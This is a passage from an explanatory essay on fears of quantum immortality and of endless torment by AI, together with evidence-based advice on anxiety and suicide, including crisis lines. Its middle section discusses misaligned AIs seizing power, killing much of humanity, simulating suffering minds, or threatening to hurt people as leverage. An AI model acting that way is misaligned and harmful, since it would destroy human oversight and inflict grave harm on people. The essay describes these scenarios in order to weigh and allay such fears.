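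Aranyosi (2012), in *Should we fear quantum torment?*, accepts the case for immortality but reaches a conclusion "much more reassuring" than Lewis's. He thinks the branching that matters comes before you lose consciousness, not just before you die, so you should expect to avoid an accident rather than barely survive it. He also argues that a damaged brain has less capacity to suffer, and that people who wake from a coma often remember nothing of it. What Lewis describes as endless suffering might then be one very short moment of awareness.

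A commenter in the 2019 thread, who had once found quantum immortality terrifying but no longer worried about it, extended the point about brain damage. If luck preserves only what consciousness needs, the commenter argued, everything else should decay as usual, including the ability to feel pain. The result might resemble going under anesthesia without ever quite losing consciousness.

Turchin objects that some conditions, such as depression or paralysis, cause great suffering for a long time but leave consciousness intact. He expects medical progress to make these less of a danger. Aranyosi's argument is most convincing for the last stages of dying, when the brain is failing. It has little bearing on someone whose brain stays healthy, and an AI could in principle keep a brain healthy.

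*Quantum Suicide?*, a physicist's answer to a frightened reader on the University of Illinois site Physics Van, states that nothing in quantum mechanics favors misery over other states. This is true, but Lewis's fear came from the way bodies fail, and the fear of AI comes from the goals an AI might have, so neither depends on quantum mechanics favoring misery.

### How likely is it that an AI would torture people?

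A misaligned AI has more obvious reasons to kill people than to torture them. People might resist it or be in the way of its factories. To torture them, it would have to keep spending resources on them and have some goal that their suffering served, and an AI indifferent to people would have no such goal.

The most detailed recent estimate of what happens to people after a takeover is *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He guesses that if misaligned AIs seized power, about half of the people then alive would die, and the chance of human extinction would be 25 percent. Most of the deaths would come from the takeover itself or from industrial growth that made Earth uninhabitable. Keeping people alive would take less than a billionth of the resources the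 AIs could eventually reach, so even a very slight wish to do so might be enough.

If that is roughly right, people who lived through a takeover would not be rare survivors in a tiny branch. Counting only the futures in which you survive means dividing by the chance of survival, here about a half, so it would double the chance of whatever happened to the survivors. A commenter on LessWrong expected 89 percent of people to die, which would raise the chance about ninefold. Neither increase would make a remote possibility nearly certain. Quantum immortality could do that only if almost nobody survived and most of those who did were in torment.

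Survival might still be unpleasant. A critic of the Redwood estimate argued that an AI's weak concern for people would probably become distorted, and that an arrangement that satisfied the AI might not be good for them. Redwood's researcher also considers an AI that actively wants to harm people, which he thinks is unlikely but not negligible. For example, an AI might threaten to hurt people to influence someone who cares about them, and the outcome could be worse than death. He gives no probability for torture.

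In *S-risks*, Daniel (2017) argued that risks of extreme suffering, or s-risks, are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI. Worried readers can easily take this to be about their own future, but most of his examples involve artificial minds. People might create huge numbers of digital beings that can suffer but can't tell anyone. A misaligned AI might run simulations of conscious beings to learn something, regardless of what they felt. Daniel also worried that conflicts could cause suffering that nobody wanted for its own sake. He thought it "very unlikely" that anyone would build an AI whose ultimate goal was to create suffering, so his argument gives little support to the fear that an AI will torture you personally.

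The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published his talk, later published an introduction called *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. The guide is more cautious about the extreme cases and describes the worst s-risks as much less likely than human extinction.

When one person asked whether an AI would torture humanity forever, a replier suggested the chance was one in a million, or perhaps one in a billion. The replier assumed that the worst pain might be 100 times as intense as the greatest pleasure and that a very good future had a 50 percent chance, and calculated that expected pleasure was 5,000 times expected suffering. The asker then worried that language models might want revenge, and the replier raised the estimate to "more than one in a hundred for suffering risks."

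Taken literally, that is an increase of at least ten thousand times within one conversation. The replier may have meant that the odds were longer than one in a hundred, since the remark was supposed to be reassuring. The new figure also covered milder suffering than eternal torture. Either way, the 5,000-to-1 comparison no longer held. The replier had thought of another way things could go wrong, but had no new evidence about what AIs would do. Neither number is a measurement, and a frightened person has no reason to treat the higher one as the truth. The replier still thought that a failure would be much more likely to end in oblivion than in torture, and that people had time to see how AI developed.

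Two surveys offer little evidence about how likely people think an AI catastrophe that causes lasting suffering is. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an online poll from the end of 2025, listed a "suffering catastrophe" among the outcomes that might count as doom, but included no question about its likelihood. The 12 people who estimated the chance that very capable AI would cause mass loss of life gave a median of 15 percent. In a survey from February 2026, 59 respondents gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future before 2100. That figure covers futures in which people die, live comfortably without power, or suffer, and the survey's headline results don't separate them.

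## What advice did the worried receive, and is it sound?

Most of the advice was sound. Commenters told frightened people to calm down before reasoning, spend time away from the subject, talk to someone they trust and get professional help. Clinical research broadly supports all of these suggestions. Arguing about the odds often brings only brief relief, and telling a suicidal person that death would not be an escape can do harm.

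If you are thinking about suicide, you can talk to someone now by calling or texting 988 in the United States or Canada, or by calling Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom or Ireland, or Lifeline on 13 11 14 in Australia. If you think you might act on the thoughts soon, call the local emergency number and ask someone to stay with you.

### Calming down and stepping back

One especially careful reply to the person who feared endless torture by an AI began with the physical effects of anxiety. The replier explained that a racing heart and tense muscles help against a nearby physical threat but make it harder to think about the distant future. The replier recommended breathing more slowly, taking a break from whatever set off the anxiety, and noticing its physical sensations without judging them.

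*Treatment of Obsessions*, a trial by Whittal, Woody and colleagues (2010), gives this advice some support. It randomly assigned 73 adults with distressing, unwanted thoughts to a waiting list, training in managing stress, or cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people change how they interpret and respond to their thoughts. Both treatments worked much better than waiting, and the therapy had at most a small advantage over the stress training. People can apparently get better without first settling whether their thoughts are true.

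Another replier suggested spending a few weeks enjoying nature and promised that nothing bad would happen in the meantime. A smaller change was enough for one LessWrong reader, who had been sleeping badly while reading about extinction risk before bed. The book was *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and the reader hadn't connected it with the bad sleep until someone close pointed it out. After giving up the book, the reader slept well again while still doing AI research. This is only one case, but the change is easy to try.

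In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people and found that headlines about catastrophic AI risks made readers more concerned about those risks. They did not measure how many readers were distressed.

Stepping back from a thought is different from trying never to have it. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked students not to think about a white bear for five minutes and to ring a bell whenever they did. The students kept ringing the bell, and when the researchers later told them to think about the bear, they thought about it more than students who had been free to do so from the start.

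For years, many psychologists took this to mean that suppression backfires, but newer evidence is more mixed. In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson (2023) gave 120 adults in 16 countries three days of online training. Some repeatedly looked at a reminder of an event they feared and stopped themselves from imagining the event for a few seconds. Their fears became less vivid and their mental health improved, with no sign of a rebound. However, this short exercise began with a reminder of the fear, which is different from trying to keep a subject out of your mind all day.

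In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, the LessWrong writer Ruby thinks it is good to put painful feelings aside for a while but bad to try to avoid them all the time. This distinction is sensible, and by that standard a few weeks off or a rule against reading about AI at night is fine.

### Why arguing about the odds often fails

Many of the worried wanted a number or a proof, and repliers tried to supply one. Even a good estimate might not have helped for long. The person who feared torture thanked a replier for one estimate and, in the same message, raised a new possibility that it didn't cover.

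A commenter on another frightened user's post had distinguished two kinds of worry. Some people worry because of a particular danger, and discussing the risks and precautions can help them. Others are prone to worry and move from one fear to the next. The commenter warned that no amount of rational discussion cures the second kind, and that talking about it often makes the person more scared. The commenter urged the poster to work out which kind they had, and to get psychological help if it was the second.

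Psychologists call the second pattern reassurance seeking. The person repeatedly asks for proof that a feared thing will not happen, which may relieve anxiety briefly and then sustain it. In *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy*, Lucock, Morley and colleagues (1997) followed 60 patients after a doctor had examined their stomachs and told them that nothing serious was wrong. Everyone worried less at first. Among those who were generally anxious about their health, the worry had returned within a day and was still there a year later.

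Rolfe and Burton's *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease* (2013) reviewed 14 randomized trials with 3,828 patients who were unlikely to be seriously ill. Testing did not reduce their worry about illness or their general anxiety, even though a medical examination provides far better evidence than anyone can offer about the motives of a future AI.

Argument can still help a person who thinks quantum immortality makes torture nearly certain. That person has made a mistake about probability and deserves a clear explanation of it. The commenter in *looking for answers about quantum immortality* got over the same fear partly by reasoning, but had thought about it for a long time, and we can't tell how much of the relief came from the argument. If you have already understood the answer and nothing new has happened since, asking again is unlikely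 to help.

### Asking someone close and getting professional help

One replier urged a person who had written about suicide to ask a loved one how the writer's mood had seemed lately. People who are struggling can reason themselves into almost anything without noticing, but someone who knows them may see that they have stopped sleeping or seeing people, even without understanding many-worlds. Asking also gives the loved one a chance to help.

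Others recommended professional help. Turchin did so in the 2019 thread, although he takes quantum immortality seriously. A commenter who works in psychiatry argued that a worry with a real cause can still do more harm than good, and that medical help is an option when it does. The commenter had once given therapy to someone anxious about superintelligent AI, and thought that talking had helped even though it couldn't remove the original problem.

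A reader of Ruby's longer guide hesitated to try therapy because a therapist who knew little about AI might not understand, or might become frightened too. But a therapist doesn't have to work out what AI will do. In exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, patients gradually face whatever sets off their fear and refrain from the rituals they use to relieve it. To learn to carry on without an answer, somebody with an obsessive fear of AI might face a short written statement that the future is uncertain and refrain from searching for another estimate of the odds.

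*Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Exposure and Ritual Prevention, Clomipramine, and Their Combination in the Treatment of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Foa, Liebowitz et al., 2005) tested this treatment in 122 adults over 12 weeks. About 62 percent of those who started exposure therapy improved substantially, compared with 42 percent of those given the drug clomipramine, 70 percent given both, and 8 percent given a placebo. Exposure can be very unpleasant, and some patients dropped out, so it is better to do it with a trained therapist than to improvise by reading frightening posts.

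Therapy can also reduce the fear of death. *The effects of psychosocial interventions on death anxiety* (Menzies, Zuccala and colleagues, 2018) combined 15 randomized trials. On average, treatment reduced the fear by a little under half a standard deviation, and cognitive behavioral therapy worked best. People who fear quantum torment have almost the opposite fear, that death will never come. Both fears involve dwelling on something nobody can check, but that is only a reason to hope that similar methods would work.

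None of these trials recruited people because they feared endless survival or torture by an AI. No one can tell from a forum post whether its author has an obsessive disorder, an anxiety disorder, depression or none of these. A professional can find out by talking to them, and the right treatment depends on the answer.

### Working on the problem

Several people who replied suggested doing something about AI risk. One told a worried person to help spread awareness, but said they needn't devote their life to it because plenty of others were already working on it. A volunteer with PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, called action the antidote to anxiety. The volunteer started by handing out flyers and expected to be humiliated, but almost everyone was nice. The volunteer still gets anxious, but now about talking to people and preparing presentations rather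 than about the end of the world.

*Climate change anxiety and mental health* (Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 284 young adults, offers a partial test. People with more climate anxiety tended to have more symptoms of depression, but the link was weaker or absent among those who took part in collective action. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so activism may have protected people, or people who were coping better may have been more likely to become activists.

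Action also suits the fear of quantum immortality less well than the fear of extinction. Campaigning cannot change whether the universe branches, and AI safety work keeps people in daily contact with the subject that frightens them. The volunteer made an exception for anyone in an acute crisis, who should put getting well first while others carry on the work.

### Three longer guides

Three LessWrong writers have published longer guides to living with the prospect of an AI catastrophe. They write mainly about extinction, so only part of their advice applies to a reader who fears being unable to die.

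In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a normal life is worth living even if doom is likely soon. He told readers to keep saving money, to avoid debts they didn't expect to repay, and not to give up on having children. Nobody knows when a catastrophe will come, if it comes at all, and even a decade is long enough for reckless decisions to do harm. One reader returned to the post whenever AI frightened them, to avoid making foolish choices. Parts of it are dated, including the advice to learn to code, but the case against wrecking your life over an uncertain forecast still holds.

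Ruby's *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) is more about feelings. Ruby thinks that catastrophe is very likely and compares expecting it to living with a terminal illness that everyone you love also has. Ruby advises readers first to make room for the grief and fear, because fighting them makes them worse, and then to pursue whatever is still good in life, such as music, good meals and time with family, even if the fear remains. Ruby bases this loosely on acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people practice letting painful feelings be present while they act on what matters to them.

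Ruby also tells readers not to look away from doom or cope by distracting themselves. That may suit people who ignore the subject, but it is poor advice for someone who already thinks about little else. Ruby partly recognizes this and recommends exposure and response prevention for people who can't stop thinking about doom. A commenter replied that the guide itself resembled a compulsion, because so much effort went into finding a slightly different way to think about doom in the hope of feeling different. The commenter suggested spending a few minutes privately entertaining the thought that the chance of doom is close to zero. Neither was writing as a clinician, and the commenter couldn't diagnose Ruby from a post.

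Ruby warns that people can mistake the strength of an emotion for certainty about the belief behind it. This applies directly to the fear of torment, because people can be terrified of an outcome because of how bad it would be, even if it is unlikely.

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, which was online by December 2025, Yudkowsky describes how he copes with expecting the world to end. He considers going mad in the face of doom a cliché and refuses to behave that way. He reminds himself that the end of the world is not about him. He also decides to stay sane, by refusing to picture himself falling apart as the natural response to bad news. He doubts that many people can copy any of this and tells them to find their own methods.

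Readers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's post helped. The person who had asked him to write it said they had become melodramatic about AI and found it useful to hear that they could choose not to be. The reader with the bedtime book complained that nothing in the post helped directly with anxiety, since the lost sleep had nothing to do with being dramatic. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky had never promised it would. The complaint is still fair, because many people can decide not to make a show of distress, but it is much harder to stop a racing heart at night that way. Yudkowsky makes an exception for problems with brain chemistry, which he says people may be unable to solve by thinking and medication may treat better.

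### What people said about suicide

People who replied urged the worried not to kill themselves. One suspected that someone who spends a lot of time on scenarios that might justify suicide may be unknowingly looking for permission. Another argued that nobody understands the far future well enough to weigh its risks, so the ordinary reasons for staying alive, including the person's own life and the people around them, come first. A third told the asker, "You are worth it," and offered to talk by phone the next day.

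Some repliers also argued that death would not work. In *looking for answers about quantum immortality*, one of them warned that if quantum torment were real, a suicide attempt would only bring it on sooner. The asker hadn't proposed suicide, and objected that people were reading strange things into a plan to die naturally. There would have been nothing wrong with asking about suicide. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies, and none found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked. The replier instead gave a warning that repeated what had frightened the asker.

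This argument is a poor safeguard. It depends on quantum immortality, which O'Brien reports that even believers in many-worlds dispute, so anyone who relies on it could lose that protection after reading a good objection. For someone who does believe it, the argument confirms that they are trapped. One commenter on a post about suicide wrote that there would never be any escape.

Feeling trapped is dangerous in itself. In *Psychological processes and repeat suicidal behavior* (2013), O'Connor, Smyth and colleagues questioned 70 people in hospital after a suicide attempt and checked their records four years later. Entrapment predicted another attempt even after the researchers accounted for depression and hopelessness. The study was small and concerned entrapment in general, but it is a good reason not to persuade a desperate person that there is no way out.

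There are firmer reasons to stay alive that don't depend on physics. Suicidal crises usually pass, even when the person can't imagine feeling any other way. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had harmed themselves. In the studies that followed people for more than nine years, about 93 percent had not died by suicide.

Treatment improves the chances further. In *Cognitive Therapy for the Prevention of Suicide Attempts* (2005), Brown, Ten Have and colleagues followed 120 adults who had recently attempted suicide. All were assigned to usual care, and some were randomly chosen to have ten sessions of cognitive therapy as well. Over the next 18 months, 24 percent of the therapy group made another attempt, compared with 42 percent of the others.

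Even a short conversation can help if it ends with a plan. *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,640 patients. Some hospitals helped patients write down their warning signs, what calms them, whom they can call and how to make their surroundings safer, and phoned them after they went home. Over six months, about 3 percent of these patients showed suicidal behavior, compared with about 5 percent at hospitals that gave usual care. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap. A doctor, a therapist or a crisis line can help someone write a plan like this.
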